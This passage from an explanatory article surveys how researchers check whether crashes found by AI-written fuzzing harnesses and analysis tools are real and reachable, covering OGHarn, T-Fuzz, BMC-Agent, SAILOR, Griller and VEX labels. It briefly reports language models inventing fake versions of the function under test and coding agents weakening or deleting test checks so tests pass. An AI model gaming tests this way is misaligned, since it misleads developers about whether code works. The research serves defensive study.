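The coverage test works because libraries usually reject malformed data early. If valid and malformed files lead to the same behaviour, the harness is probably not delivering the data properly. OGHarn discards nearly every change it tries. For libGEOS, it kept 550 changes and discarded 338,161.

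OGHarn produced 1,452 harnesses across 20 libraries. Sherman and Nagy fuzzed them briefly and flagged 38 that crashed often or stopped reaching new code. They checked those 38 by hand and found that none misused its library. They then ran up to ten harnesses per library for 24 hours, five times. OGHarn's harnesses found 41 bugs, all of which the libraries' developers confirmed, and reported no false ones. Hopper found 10 real bugs and reported 54 false ones, 45 of which were due to invalid data or arguments.

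OGHarn's lack of false findings is impressive, but it is based on 41 bugs in nine libraries, since the harnesses for the other 11 libraries found nothing. Even if 7 percent of OGHarn's findings were false in the long run, a sample of 41 would contain no false ones about one time in twenty.

Language models also sometimes invent the code they are supposed to test. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several models little more than the declaration of a target function. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 61 harnesses that passed the usual tests, but 24 of them contained a fake version of the target, as did 10 of GPT-5 Mini's 56 passing harnesses. Newer models may do this less often.

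The group's own system, HarnessAgent, which first appeared in 2025, rejects such fakes. It also requires the harness to call the target, run for 60 seconds without crashing, and reach new code during that time. Within three attempts, it produced an acceptable harness for 87 percent of the C functions tested and 81 percent of the C++ functions.

A search for bugs in 11 projects using HarnessAgent turned up 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, a false-positive rate of 74 percent. The false crashes occurred because the harnesses called functions before the library was in the right state, passed invalid arguments, or freed memory that the library still owned.

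HarnessAgent and OGHarn apply similar tests, so the tests alone do not explain the difference. OGHarn uses only functions listed in public headers, while HarnessAgent also targets internal functions, which have stricter and less well-documented requirements. OGHarn's conservative approach may also make it miss bugs. Both were run on c-ares, cJSON, lcms and libpcap, though probably not on the same versions. HarnessAgent reported three real bugs and 14 false ones there, while OGHarn reported no bugs, real or false.

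Automatic tests of this kind judge a harness by how it behaves, so they can miss a mistake that has no visible effect during the test. The broken libyaml harness compiled, ran without crashing and reached new code. A harness that misuses a library only on rare inputs can easily pass a 60-second test. HarnessAgent's test for fakes looks only for functions with the same name as the target, so it would miss the helper function that a model invented to prepare the target's input in one harness for the BIND 9 name server. FalseCrashReducer, a tool by Amusuo and colleagues, instead checks whether the program's real callers could produce the crash.

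The tests can also reject good harnesses. If an ordinary sample file triggers a bug in a library function, every correct harness for that function will crash on the file, and OGHarn will discard them all. Misuse and real bugs can be hard to separate even by hand. One of the 38 harnesses that Sherman and Nagy flagged kept crashing libGEOS by passing overlong text to a function that expects two strings of nine characters each. The crash exposed a real bug, though it looked like a clear case of invalid arguments. libGEOS was supposed to check the length of both strings but checked only one, and its developers fixed the bug.

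## Testing whether the flaw exists in the unmodified program

When an agent has edited the program under test, a reviewer can run the crashing input on the original program. If the original crashes in the same way, the edit did not cause the crash. If it doesn't crash, the flaw may still be there. Suppose the agent disabled the code that rejects files with a wrong checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents to reveal damage. The file that crashed the edited program probably has a wrong checksum, so the original will reject it. The same file with a correct checksum might crash the original too.

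Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer (2018) worked on this problem years before AI agents wrote test code. Their tool, *T-Fuzz*, removes checks from a program, fuzzes the altered copy, then calculates whether each crash could also occur in the original.

### How T-Fuzz removes checks

A fuzzer that generates random inputs gets stuck at checks it cannot pass by guessing. One of the paper's examples is a decompression program that accepts a file only if it begins with the letters SECO, lists 95 printable characters without repeats, and has the correct checksum. The code after those checks has a memory error that random inputs will almost never reach.

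The three checks only reject files that are damaged or of the wrong type, and none is there to prevent the error. Peng and colleagues call such checks non-critical. Removing one exposes the code behind it without creating a new bug. A critical check is one the program needs to work, such as a length check in code that reads network packets. Without it, the program may crash in ways the original never could.

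Reliably telling critical checks from non-critical ones would take a slow analysis of every check, so T-Fuzz does not attempt it. When the fuzzer stops reaching new code, T-Fuzz lists all the checks that no input has passed. It excludes checks in code outside the scope of the test and checks that lead only to a short error routine. The rest are candidates for removal. Some candidates will be critical, so some of the resulting crashes will be artifacts.

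In a compiled program, a check is a conditional jump, an instruction that sends the program one of two ways depending on whether a condition is true. T-Fuzz copies the program and reverses the jump, so inputs that used to fail the check now pass it. The other instructions keep their addresses, and T-Fuzz records the address of each jump it reverses. A later analysis can therefore trace a crash through the altered copy and identify where the original would have gone the other way. When an AI agent rewrites a whole function, a reviewer can still list the edits, but the two versions no longer match instruction by instruction.

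### Tracing a crash back to the original

T-Fuzz's crash analyser reruns the altered copy on the crashing input. It uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and works out what must be true of them for the program to follow a particular path. Along the way it builds a list of conditions for the original program:

- At a jump that T-Fuzz left alone, it adds the condition that the run satisfied.
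- At a reversed jump, it adds the opposite of that condition, because the original program requires the opposite in order to go the same way.
- At the crash, it adds the immediate cause, such as the memory address that the program tried to use.

T-Fuzz then gives the whole list of conditions to a solver, software that searches for values that satisfy all of them. If the solver finds such values, they form an input that should lead the original program down the same path to the same crash. If the conditions contradict each other, T-Fuzz labels the crash a false positive.

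Peng and colleagues work through two small examples. One program reads two numbers, x and y. If x equals 0xdeadbeef, a single value out of more than four billion, the program writes a zero to the memory address y. This is a real bug, since whoever supplies y can make the program overwrite memory. The fuzzer never guesses x, so T-Fuzz reverses the check, and the altered copy crashes on x = 0 and y = 1. The original would ignore that input, because x is wrong. The analyser collects these conditions for the original:

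x = 0xdeadbeef and y = 1

Both can be true at once. The bug is real, and these two values are the input that triggers it in the original program.

The other program stores four secret characters and prints the one whose position, or index, the user chooses. It first checks that the index lies between 0 and 3. With that check reversed, only invalid indexes get through, and the altered copy crashes on 0x12345678, which is about 305 million. The conditions are:

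0 ≤ index ≤ 3 and index = 0x12345678

No number satisfies both, so the crash is an artifact. The check that T-Fuzz removed was the one that kept the program safe.

The last condition requires the index to equal the value that caused the crash, so a contradiction rules out only that crash and does not prove that the code is sound. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly allowed indexes from 0 to 4. An index of 4 would read past the end of the four characters, so the original program would have a real bug. The analyser would still reject the crash, because an index between 0 and 4 cannot equal 0x12345678.

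### How many real bugs the analyser rejects

The main trial used 296 programs with known flaws from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. T-Fuzz found real bugs in 166 of them. Driller, a fuzzer that uses symbolic execution to get past checks without removing them, found bugs in 121, and the widely used fuzzer AFL found bugs in 105.

To see how many artifacts came with those bugs, Peng and colleagues counted the alerts that T-Fuzz raised on 15 of the DARPA programs and on LAVA-M, a set of four small utilities with planted bugs.

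| Programs | Alerts | Real bugs among them | Real bugs the analyser rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA sample | 42 | 15 | 3 |
| LAVA-M: base64 | 47 | 43 | 3 |
| LAVA-M: md5sum | 55 | 49 | 15 |
| LAVA-M: uniq | 29 | 26 | 3 |
| LAVA-M: who | 70 | 63 | 8 |

There were 2.8 alerts per real bug on the DARPA programs and 1.1 on LAVA-M, so removing checks caused fewer artifacts than one might fear. The analyser rejected all the artifacts, but it also rejected some real bugs. On the DARPA sample, it rejected 27 artifacts and three of the 15 real bugs. Across LAVA-M, it rejected 20 artifacts and 29 real bugs, or between 6 and 30 percent of the real bugs in each program. A reviewer who skipped the analysis on LAVA-M would have looked at 20 useless alerts but kept all 29 bugs. The analysis seems much more worthwhile on the DARPA sample, where artifacts were more common.

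Half of the LAVA-M losses were in md5sum, where the bugs sit behind checks on an MD5 hash. Solvers cannot practically work backwards from a hash to a file that produces it, so they give no answer. T-Fuzz rejects the crash in that case, because Peng and colleagues preferred losing some real bugs to burdening people with false alarms. Its "false positive" label can therefore mean either that the crash is impossible in the original program or that the solver gave no answer.

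T-Fuzz rejected a real bug in the DARPA program CROMU_00030 even though the solver gave a definite answer. The program simulates a game played over a wireless network. A counter starts at 0 and rises by one each time a packet from the player passes a series of checks, including a checksum. When the counter reaches 9, the program reads up to 25 bytes into a space meant for five.

T-Fuzz reversed the test on the counter. The altered copy went straight to the faulty code and crashed within two minutes of fuzzing. The analyser then collected two conditions for the original:

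counter = 0 and counter ≥ 9

These contradict each other, so the analyser rejected the crash. The original program cannot take the shortcut that the altered copy took, but the analyser checked no other route. A player who sends nine valid packets will reach the same faulty code with the counter at 9. Peng and colleagues recognised the bug only by examining the program themselves.

Artifacts can also hide real bugs. In three of the DARPA programs where Driller found a bug and T-Fuzz did not, the altered copy crashed on an artifact before it reached the real bug. The symbolic-execution software could not handle the four larger programs that Peng and colleagues tried, which process images and PDF files. They inspected the crashes from those programs and found three new bugs.

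### Stand-ins for a program's surroundings

AI agents often leave the code under test unchanged but replace something it depends on, such as another function or a database, with a stand-in called a stub or mock. The fake functions that Yang and colleagues found in some harnesses were an extreme case because they replaced the function under test itself.

A stand-in that is too permissive creates artifacts in the same way as a removed check. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop's function that looks up an order and subtracts the discount from the subtotal. Suppose the shop's real database rejects any order whose discount exceeds its subtotal. A stand-in that can return any order may return one like that, and the balance will be negative. The stand-in leaves out a condition that the database enforces, much as T-Fuzz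 removes a condition from the program. Both changes allow runs that cannot happen in normal use, and a failure that occurs only in those runs is an artifact.

A stand-in can also hide real flaws by being too strict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android audio driver with a list of 16 items. The driver takes a number from the user, rejects it if it is above 16, and otherwise uses it to decide how many items to write. The user's number is 64 bits long, but the driver copies it into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lower 32 bits. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check because it is below 16, but it becomes 17 when copied, so the driver writes past the end of the list.

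A language model that sets up a test of this code might reasonably let the number range from 0 to 16, as it would in normal use. An analysis tool would then correctly report that no error can occur in the test, although one can occur in the driver. Li and colleagues' tool, EVIDENT, avoids this by letting such numbers take any value their type can hold. The language model writes the test setup, and a conventional analysis tool decides whether the error is possible in it. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the analysis rules out the error and the setup passes a set of checks for common mistakes. If the analysis reaches no result, EVIDENT keeps the warning and marks it unresolved.

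EVIDENT was tested on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. Depending on the language model, it dismissed between 78 and 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. Methods that let GPT-5.5 make the final decision dismissed more false alarms, but also dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs.

Running without errors is weak evidence that a stand-in is accurate. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) reports that coding agents repairing a failing test often make it pass by weakening or deleting the checks on how the code uses the stand-in.

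### Putting the real functions back

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system that finds failures with parts of a program replaced by stand-ins, then tests whether each failure still occurs without them. It uses bounded model checking, in which a solver considers every way a piece of code can run up to a fixed number of steps. The solver either finds a run that breaks a rule, such as by reading outside a buffer, or establishes that no such run exists within the limit. Large programs are too complex to check whole, so BMC-Agent checks one function at a time and replaces many of the functions that function calls with stand-ins.

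Language-model agents write a contract for each function, which lists its preconditions and what it guarantees when they are met. A stand-in for the function may return anything the contract allows.

The paper's example is `read_u32`, a function that reads four bytes from a memory address without checking that four are available. An agent's first precondition might require only that callers supply an address. The solver then finds a failure in which fewer than four bytes are readable there. As with the LibRaw crash, the function can fail, but nothing in the program calls it that way. The agent therefore changes the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the solver finds the function safe.

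Such changes are risky because a strict enough precondition will make any failure disappear, including a real one. BMC-Agent accepts a stricter precondition only if the solver finds no known caller that would violate it. In a run on 600 functions, it went through 611 rounds of refinement and rejected 95 proposed changes. The safeguard covers only known callers, so an outside program that passed `read_u32` too short a buffer could still crash it.

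Each failure that the solver finds has to pass four tests:

1. Feasibility. BMC-Agent swaps the real functions back in for the stand-ins, keeps the inputs the same and runs the solver again. If the failure disappears, it depended on something a stand-in did that the real function would not.
2. Callers. The solver works upwards through the program to see whether each calling function could pass on the required values.
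3. Replay. An agent writes a program that starts from the highest of those callers, and BMC-Agent runs it. Crashes during the set-up do not count.
4. Realism audit. Fixed rules reject known kinds of artifact, and a language model then judges whether the failure could arise in the deployed system. A replay on an ordinary computer cannot rule out, for example, that the failure depends on a hardware state that never occurs.

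Like T-Fuzz's analysis, BMC-Agent's feasibility test considers only the values that caused the original failure. But after rejecting a failure, BMC-Agent can tighten the contract to exclude those values and run the solver again, which may find other values that cause the same failure. T-Fuzz might have found the faulty index of 4 if it had worked this way.

Sun and colleagues tested BMC-Agent on VibeOS, a small operating system written largely with AI. The solver produced 3,670 failures, which BMC-Agent reduced to 785 by merging similar ones. Of these, 161 reached the realism audit and 43 reached the final report. The researchers read the source code and confirmed 21 of the 43. FM-Agent, which reasons about contracts with a language model instead of a solver, reported 120 problems in the same code, and the researchers confirmed 20. BMC-Agent's reports were more reliable, but the researchers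 did not confirm about half of them, even after four tests.

The researchers also switched off parts of the system and reran it on 47 functions that contained 11 of the confirmed bugs. Without replay, it found seven of them. Without the realism audit, it found only one, because the audit is not just a filter; its verdicts also guide the agents when they correct the contracts. These figures probably exaggerate how much each part contributes, because the researchers counted only bugs that the full system had already found.

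Better evidence comes from people who had no part in the work. Sun and colleagues sent 42 fixes to Linux maintainers, who had accepted 14 into the main version by 23 November 2026. Most of these concern drivers that mishandle failures when starting up or suspending a device. They are real bugs in the original program, though not necessarily vulnerabilities.

### Replaying a failure on the original source

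SAILOR, the tool in *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (Shafiuzzaman, Desai and colleagues, 2026), alters much more of the program. A language model extracts a slice of code around a suspicious line, disables branches that do not lead to the line, reduces loops to a single pass, trims the data structures and replaces other functions with stand-ins. Symbolic execution then searches the slice for inputs that cause a memory error. To check whether an error is real, SAILOR replays the input on the project's unmodified source code, built with AddressSanitizer.

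In ten C and C++ projects, symbolic execution found 1,345 errors in the slices, and 421 of them led to a crash on replay. Of the other 924, the researchers identified 19 as crashes in the stand-ins. The remaining 905 were inconclusive, but at least one, in the database software SQLite, was real. SAILOR had flagged it, but the replay could not recreate a valid database. The researchers also ran the coding agent Claude Code separately for comparison, and it triggered the same flaw in unmodified SQLite.

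The 421 confirmed crashes also call for some caution. The source code is original, but the program that replays the input calls an internal function directly and fills in the data structures by hand. In the paper's main example, from the Binutils programming tools, symbolic execution predicted that line 2699 of a file would copy 17 bytes into a 16-byte buffer. The replay crashed more than 400 lines earlier, on a read beyond the end of a four-byte block of memory. SAILOR counted this as confirmation because it accepts any memory error inside the project's code, but the replay program may have set up that block incorrectly.

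### A stand-in database

Granberry and colleagues replayed failures both by calling functions directly and by using the whole application, which gives some idea of how much the difference matters. They studied 11 open-source Python web applications, including the chat server Zulip. Symbolic execution cannot follow a call into a database, which rules out much of the code in such applications, so they had Claude Opus 5.5 write a stand-in database for each one. Claude also wrote contracts for 5,406 functions. CrossHair, a symbolic-execution tool, then searched for inputs that would break a contract or crash a function.

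A stand-in that always returned the same record would have let CrossHair explore only one path. The agent's stand-ins could return any record that satisfied the rules the agent found in the application's database definitions and input checks. They can also return combinations of records that a real database never would, because they largely treat each request separately and do not track what the application has stored. Granberry and colleagues deliberately left them this permissive.

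CrossHair could run 81 percent of the functions this way. On its own it could run only 4.5 percent, and starting up the web framework without a stand-in raised that to 29.5 percent. The price was a large number of artifacts among the 2,113 functions in which CrossHair reported a failure:

| Cause of the failure | Functions |
|---|---|
| Real bug in the application | 241 |
| False positive, often due to the permissive stand-in | 1,281 |
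| Fault in the tool, filtered out automatically | 562 |
| Failure inside an installed library | 29 |

Only about one in nine of these failures was a real bug. A separate auditing agent examined each failure that passed the automatic filter and decided whether the fault lay in the application, the contract or the stand-in. For each bug the auditing agent accepted, another agent wrote a test that called the function in the unmodified application with no stand-ins. If the bug appeared again, this agent tried to trigger it through a public entry point, with the application running on a real database.

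By the end, 221 of the bugs that CrossHair found had reproduced in running code. This is lower than 241 partly because one faulty function can cause failures in several others that call it. One bug was in Zulip, which set no maximum length for new passwords but passed them to a library that accepts at most 100 characters, so a password of 108 characters caused a server error. More than half of the bugs that the researchers could trace were in functions that CrossHair could not run without the stand-ins.

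The agents that wrote the contracts had also flagged functions that looked faulty, and the separate auditing and testing agents confirmed another 829 bugs among these. For comparison, the researchers asked the model to look for bugs just by reading the code. It found 1,824 but missed about a third of the bugs CrossHair found, mostly crashes caused by unusual inputs such as empty text or strange characters.

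One of the researchers then rated a sample of 100 bugs, half from each method, without knowing which method had found which. The rater accepted as real 82 percent of the bugs that had reproduced through a public entry point, but just four of the 18 bugs that had reproduced only when a test called the function directly. Most of the rejected bugs were intended behaviour or impossible to trigger in practice, often because the user interface would have blocked the input.

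## Showing that an attacker can reach the flaw

A flaw that exists in the original program may still be out of an attacker's reach. Showing that it is reachable means establishing three claims, each stronger than the last:

- **A call path exists.** Some chain of function calls leads from the entry point to the faulty code.
- **The path is feasible.** The program can follow that chain to the fault with its own checks in force.
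- **The attacker controls the values that matter.** The fault depends on particular values, such as a length or an index, and the attacker can set them.

A call path to vulnerable code doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the flaw. For example, the database program MongoDB contains a vulnerable copy of Brotli, a compression library. *SCARVA* (2026) notes that MongoDB has a call path to the vulnerable code, but that the default configuration never selects Brotli.

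### The LibRaw crash

LibRaw reads the raw files that digital cameras produce. Its routine `crxDecodePlane`, which crashed in the example from earlier sections, takes a memory address and the number of an image plane. The address should point to a `CrxImage` object, which records the picture's number of tile rows and columns and the address of its tile table. The routine looks up each tile in turn.

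The harness crashed because its buffer was too short to hold such an object. With a longer buffer, it would almost certainly still crash, because the routine would treat some of the random bytes as the address of the tile table and try to read from that address.

Amusuo and colleagues had an agent study the surrounding code and list what the routine needs. According to the agent, the function `crxLoadRaw` should initialise the object, `crxSetupImageData` must run beforehand, and the plane number must be lower than the number of planes. If LibRaw's own callers do all this, opening a photograph can reach the routine but cannot cause either crash, because the object is always complete and LibRaw, not the photograph, supplies the table's address.

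An attacker does control the contents of the photograph, however. If a malicious file could make the set-up code record more tiles than the table holds, the routine would read beyond the table, and that would be a real vulnerability in the same lines of code. The harness's crash is not evidence for or against such a flaw, so rejecting the crash does not show that the routine is safe.

### What call graphs, traces and inputs prove

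A static call graph maps which functions call which, based on reading the code without running it. At best, it proves that a call path exists, and it can include paths that no user will ever take. For example, a project's tests typically call all its public functions, so *CAPE* (2026), a system for ranking vulnerabilities, removes test files from the graph before looking for paths.

Call graphs also leave out real paths. Programs often call a function through a variable, and a tool may be unable to tell which function the variable holds. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested two Python programs, the terminal recorder asciinema and the subdomain finder Sublist3r. They built call graphs with the analysis tool Joern, then ran the programs and recorded which functions executed.

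| Program | Functions with no path in the graph | Of these, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r | 24 | 19 |

These error rates are not typical, because both programs are cases where Joern's graph differed from one that people had drawn by hand. The hand-drawn graph was wrong too. Both graphs showed 66 of the asciinema functions as unreachable, but 57 of those ran.

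asciinema stores the command it will run in a variable, so the graph missed some calls. Restoring four of them made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. A scanner had flagged possible security problems in five of the 113, and a reviewer who trusted the graph would have dismissed them all. The researchers also tried a rule that changes "not reachable" to "unknown" where the graph looks incomplete. It changed the label on 62 of the 113 functions, but on none of those five.

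A running trace, which records what a program executed, avoids this problem. Any function that ran is reachable, at least with that input and configuration, but one that didn't run may only have needed a different input. Sublist3r, for instance, had no network access during the tests, so its code for handling successful replies never ran. A trace is also little evidence of whether a fault can occur. For example, `crxDecodePlane` may run every time someone opens a certain kind of photograph without ever receiving a bad object.

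The best evidence is an input that enters through a real entry point and triggers the flaw in the unmodified program. Such an input establishes all three claims if an attacker could supply it and the program is set up as its users run it. Failing to find one proves much less because, as Li and colleagues point out, one run is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning means ruling out every run that could trigger the bug.

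### An agent that studies the callers

Finding a working input is often hard, so Amusuo and colleagues at Purdue University and Google had agents reason about a function's callers instead. Their FalseCrashReducer adds two agents to OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's harness-writing system. Before fuzzing, one lists a function's preconditions, as it did for LibRaw, so that the agents writing the harness can respect them. The other examines crashes that an earlier agent has attributed to the program. It works out what conditions caused each crash, looks at how real callers construct the arguments, and decides whether the crash could happen from an entry point outside the project's tests.

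The researchers tried this on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading reasoning model. The system made ten attempts at a harness for each function, each with up to five rounds of improvement and five minutes of fuzzing per round.

Listing the preconditions raised the share of harnesses that met every one of them from 39 to 63 percent, but reduced the number of crashes by only 4.8 percent, from 5,080 to 4,835.

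A sample of 20 crashes suggests why the fall was so small. Sixteen occurred in functions that the agent had not analysed, 12 of them called directly by the harness and four further down the call chain. In three other cases, the list was incomplete. In the last, another agent had suggested a change to reach more code, and the change violated a precondition.

Studying the callers made a bigger difference. The second agent rejected 1,696 of the 2,785 crashes it examined, or 61 percent. For example, it rejected a crash in FlatBuffers because the project's own tool verifies each buffer before reading it. The figure of 2,785 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 70 percent of crashes were false, which would leave only 1,445. The paper does not explain the difference.

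Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses and judged only 10 reliable. In five, the agent had located the crash in the wrong place, and in two it had overlooked some of the callers. Many of the mistakes began with the earlier agent's vague or wrong description of the crash. A bad analysis can still reach the right verdict, so this does not mean that half the rejections were mistaken. But nobody checked the 1,696 rejected crashes one by one, and some may have been real bugs.

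The agent's verdicts also varied between runs. In three runs on each of 200 crashes, it gave the same verdict every time for only 137 (68 percent). It consistently rejected 130 crashes and consistently accepted six. An agent that rejected everything would be perfectly consistent, yet Amusuo and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of accuracy. A simpler prompt without step-by-step guidance led to different results in 60 percent of cases.

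Some of the disagreements were about what counts as reachable. In one case, the agent accepted a crash because three public functions could trigger it, but rejected the same crash on another run because the project itself always used those functions correctly. Either answer is defensible for a library, since other programs may call the public functions in ways its developers never see.

*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, addresses the vague descriptions by having agents reproduce each crash in a debugger, read the contents of the relevant objects, and compare them with the library's rules. In one example, a harness for the video library libaom chose between two image formats at random but always allocated memory for the smaller one. When it chose the larger format, libaom read past the end of the memory and crashed several calls deep in its own code. The mistake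 was easy to miss because the harness had called the right public function, but the debugger showed the format and the buffer size together.

FuzzAgent reported 128 candidate bugs across 20 libraries, and 102 were new bugs. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them. That record is much better than OSS-Fuzz-Gen's, but OSS-Fuzz-Gen often tests internal functions, which need more setup by their callers than the public functions FuzzAgent tests.

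### Calculating whether a crash is possible

Griller, the tool in Muralee, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Bottom-Up Testing*, relies on program analysis instead of an agent's judgement. Like OSS-Fuzz-Gen, it fuzzes a function directly and expects some of the crashes to be artifacts. It then uses symbolic execution to express each crash as a set of conditions, and works upwards through the function's callers. At each call, a solver checks whether both of these can be true:

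(the conditions for reaching the call) and (the crash conditions, with the caller's values filled in)

If the combined conditions cannot all be true at once, that call cannot cause the crash. Otherwise, they become the crash conditions for the next caller up, and the process continues until it reaches `main`, where a C program starts.

Muralee and colleagues illustrate this with a small server. Its function `add_elem` creates a buffer of a recorded size and copies data into it. The function `process_req` calls `add_elem` for both updates and new entries. For an update, it passes the request's own data and length. For a new entry, it records the request's length but copies in the three characters "HDR". A third function, `handle_req`, reads a message from the network and passes it to `process_req` only if the message asks for a new entry.

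Fuzzing `add_elem` directly produces four crashes:

| What causes the crash | Possible from `process_req`? | Possible from `handle_req`? |
|---|---|---|
| No entry to store the data in | No, it always supplies one | No |
| Buffer smaller than the data | Yes, for a new entry if the request is under three bytes | Yes |
| No data to copy | Yes, for an update | No, it never passes on updates |
| Data shorter than its stated length | Yes, for an update | No, it never passes on updates |

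Only the buffer that is too small remains, and its main condition is simple:

0 < message length < 3

An attacker chooses the message length, so all three claims hold. If the attacker sends one byte, the server creates a one-byte buffer and copies three characters into it. Two of the other crashes also looked possible from `process_req`, so a check that stopped there would have reported them, but checking one level further up showed that they were artifacts.

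This matches the results of the main test, on 48 known vulnerabilities in five open-source projects. Griller confirmed 28 and reported six false positives. It traced 15 crashes back to `main`, and all 15 were real. The six false positives and the other 13 real crashes came from traces that stopped partway, often because the fuzzer could not produce an input, such as a valid image file, that would get through the upper-level functions.

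Griller's perfect record on complete traces is encouraging, but its test was easier than OSS-Fuzz-Gen's task because the researchers told it which functions contained the vulnerabilities. It also missed 20 of the 48. In nine of those cases, it triggered the right crash but could not trace it far enough to confirm it.

Griller also ran into the problems with call graphs. At first, its graph contained only 77 percent of the calls needed for the test. Muralee and colleagues raised this to 99 percent by assuming that a call through a variable could lead to any function of the right type whose address the program uses somewhere. Griller also can't reliably produce an input that triggers the crash from the entry point, so it gives a reviewer a calculation that such an input should exist.

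The group also found six new vulnerabilities in three programs, and the maintainers have patched four of the vulnerabilities. One was in Pacman, which installs software on Arch Linux. Pacman reads the length of a file name, adds one, and allocates that many bytes. If the length is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the variable can hold, adding one wraps it round to zero. Pacman then tries to read an enormous name into a buffer with no room for it. The length arrives through a pipe, a channel between two processes, so an attacker would need to control whatever writes to the pipe.

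### Known flaws in other people's code

Reachability also matters when a program includes a library with a known vulnerability. Dependency scanners compare the names and versions of a program's libraries with a database of vulnerabilities, usually without checking how the program uses those libraries. Most of the resulting alarms are irrelevant. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites a study of Maven, a repository of Java packages, in which fewer than 1 percent of packages had a call path to vulnerable code.

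Suppliers can publish their own assessment in a standard format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, lists five reasons for declaring a product "not affected":

| Justification | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not contain the library | A product with no Java code cannot have the flaw in the Java library Log4j |
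| Vulnerable code not present | The product contains the library but not the faulty part | The compiler removed the function |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The faulty code never runs | A program uses OpenSSL only for random numbers, so it never calls the code with the Heartbleed flaw |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The code may run, but an attacker cannot influence it | A logging routine runs only during installation or after a hardware fault |
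| Inline mitigations already exist | An attacker can influence the code, but a built-in protection blocks the attack | The program cleans the input earlier on |

The last two are easy to confuse. CISA's example is EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows file sharing. If the product's file-sharing network ports are off and users cannot turn them on, the attacker has no control over the faulty code. If the ports are on but a built-in firewall blocks them, the firewall is a mitigation, and it counts only if neither users nor attackers can disable it. CISA also warns against assuming that a program has only one execution path, because an attacker may be able to divert execution.

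These labels depend on the threat model. CISA considers code beyond an attacker's control if exploiting it would require another vulnerability first. By that standard, many of the sandbox escapes Mozilla pays for would not count, since they assume the attacker has already hijacked a content process.

CISA has archived the *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) Status Justification Document (June 2022)* among material that may be out of date, but its labels are still in use. For example, *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* from Docker applies them to Docker's packaged software images. Docker uses "not in execute path" for code that an image does not call in its runtime configuration, while CISA's definition makes the stronger claim that the code can never run in the application.

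Automatic reachability checks can remove many alarms. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), a check on 12 Go projects reduced 121 reported vulnerabilities to 31, but some of the 90 it removed could have been real.

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) compares such tools with expert judgement on 75 cases, each pairing a real project with a known flaw in one of its dependencies. The experts found that only 22 of the projects were affected, and that in 38 cases the vulnerable code was unreachable. On the 30 Go cases, the published percentages imply that OSV-Scanner caught all seven affected projects but raised 22 false alarms. Turning on its reachability check cut the false alarms to 15, but the scanner then missed one of the seven. Shi and colleagues attribute the errors to inaccurate call graphs and to paths that appear in the graph but that the program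 cannot take.

AI agents did better on the full set. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave the right verdict in nearly 90 percent of cases, though a tool that always answered "not affected" would have scored 71 percent. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms than Opus 4.6 but missed more of the affected projects (27 percent, compared with 12 percent). GPT-5.5 also most often gave the right reason as well as the right verdict, doing so in 78 percent of cases. More recent models may do better.

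### Bugs that nobody can reach yet

One could argue that developers should fix unreachable bugs anyway, because a later change could make them reachable. Some of CISA's examples of code that never runs depend on circumstances that could easily change. One is an old, vulnerable file that a supplier keeps in case it needs to undo an update. Another is code that runs only with a hardware module that is not installed.

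Changing a system's settings can also make a flaw reachable. Shi and colleagues reviewed five cases in which GPT-5.5 said a flaw required a particular configuration, but the experts had labelled the code unreachable. In four of them, both descriptions were reasonable because the default settings never activated the faulty code, but other settings could. In Muralee and colleagues' example server, a new caller could expose one of the crashes that Griller had ruled out if it passed on updates and trusted the length stated in a message.

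This is a good reason to fix a function that mishandles input it is supposed to accept, but a weaker one when the caller has violated the function's preconditions. `crxDecodePlane` has no general way to tell how much memory lies behind the address it receives, so adding a check would not be enough to make it safe. Its developers could make it accept only addresses labelled as belonging to a `CrxImage`, which would catch some accidental misuse, but a harness could still attach that label to random bytes. Treating every crash from a broken precondition as a bug would leave a project little time for other work.

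If developers leave a bug unfixed because nobody can reach it, their recorded reason for thinking so determines when they need to check again. If the compiler removed the faulty function, they need to check again when the build options change. If they relied on the default settings, their conclusion may not hold for a customer who has changed them. CISA describes a VEX status as a way to help users make informed decisions, not as a final judgment.

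## Running control tests on fixed versions and harmless inputs

A proof of concept that reports success on a vulnerable program might also report success on one without the flaw. A reviewer can check for this with two kinds of control. In a patched control, they rerun the proof of concept on a version of the program where the flaw has been fixed. In a negative control, they keep the vulnerable version but replace the hostile input with a harmless one. If the flaw causes the success signal, the signal should disappear in both controls. Some benchmarks for AI agents also score success by comparing vulnerable and patched versions.

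In August 2026, Chen applied both controls to a published set of 102 attempts to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Alireza Lotfi, Charalampos Katsis and Elisa Bertino produced the set in 2025 with a system based on language models. Each attempt has a script that builds a vulnerable program and runs a proof of concept against it. The set's own notes list 71 attempts as successes and 31 as failures.

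### Four kinds of evidence

Chen asks four questions about each attempt:

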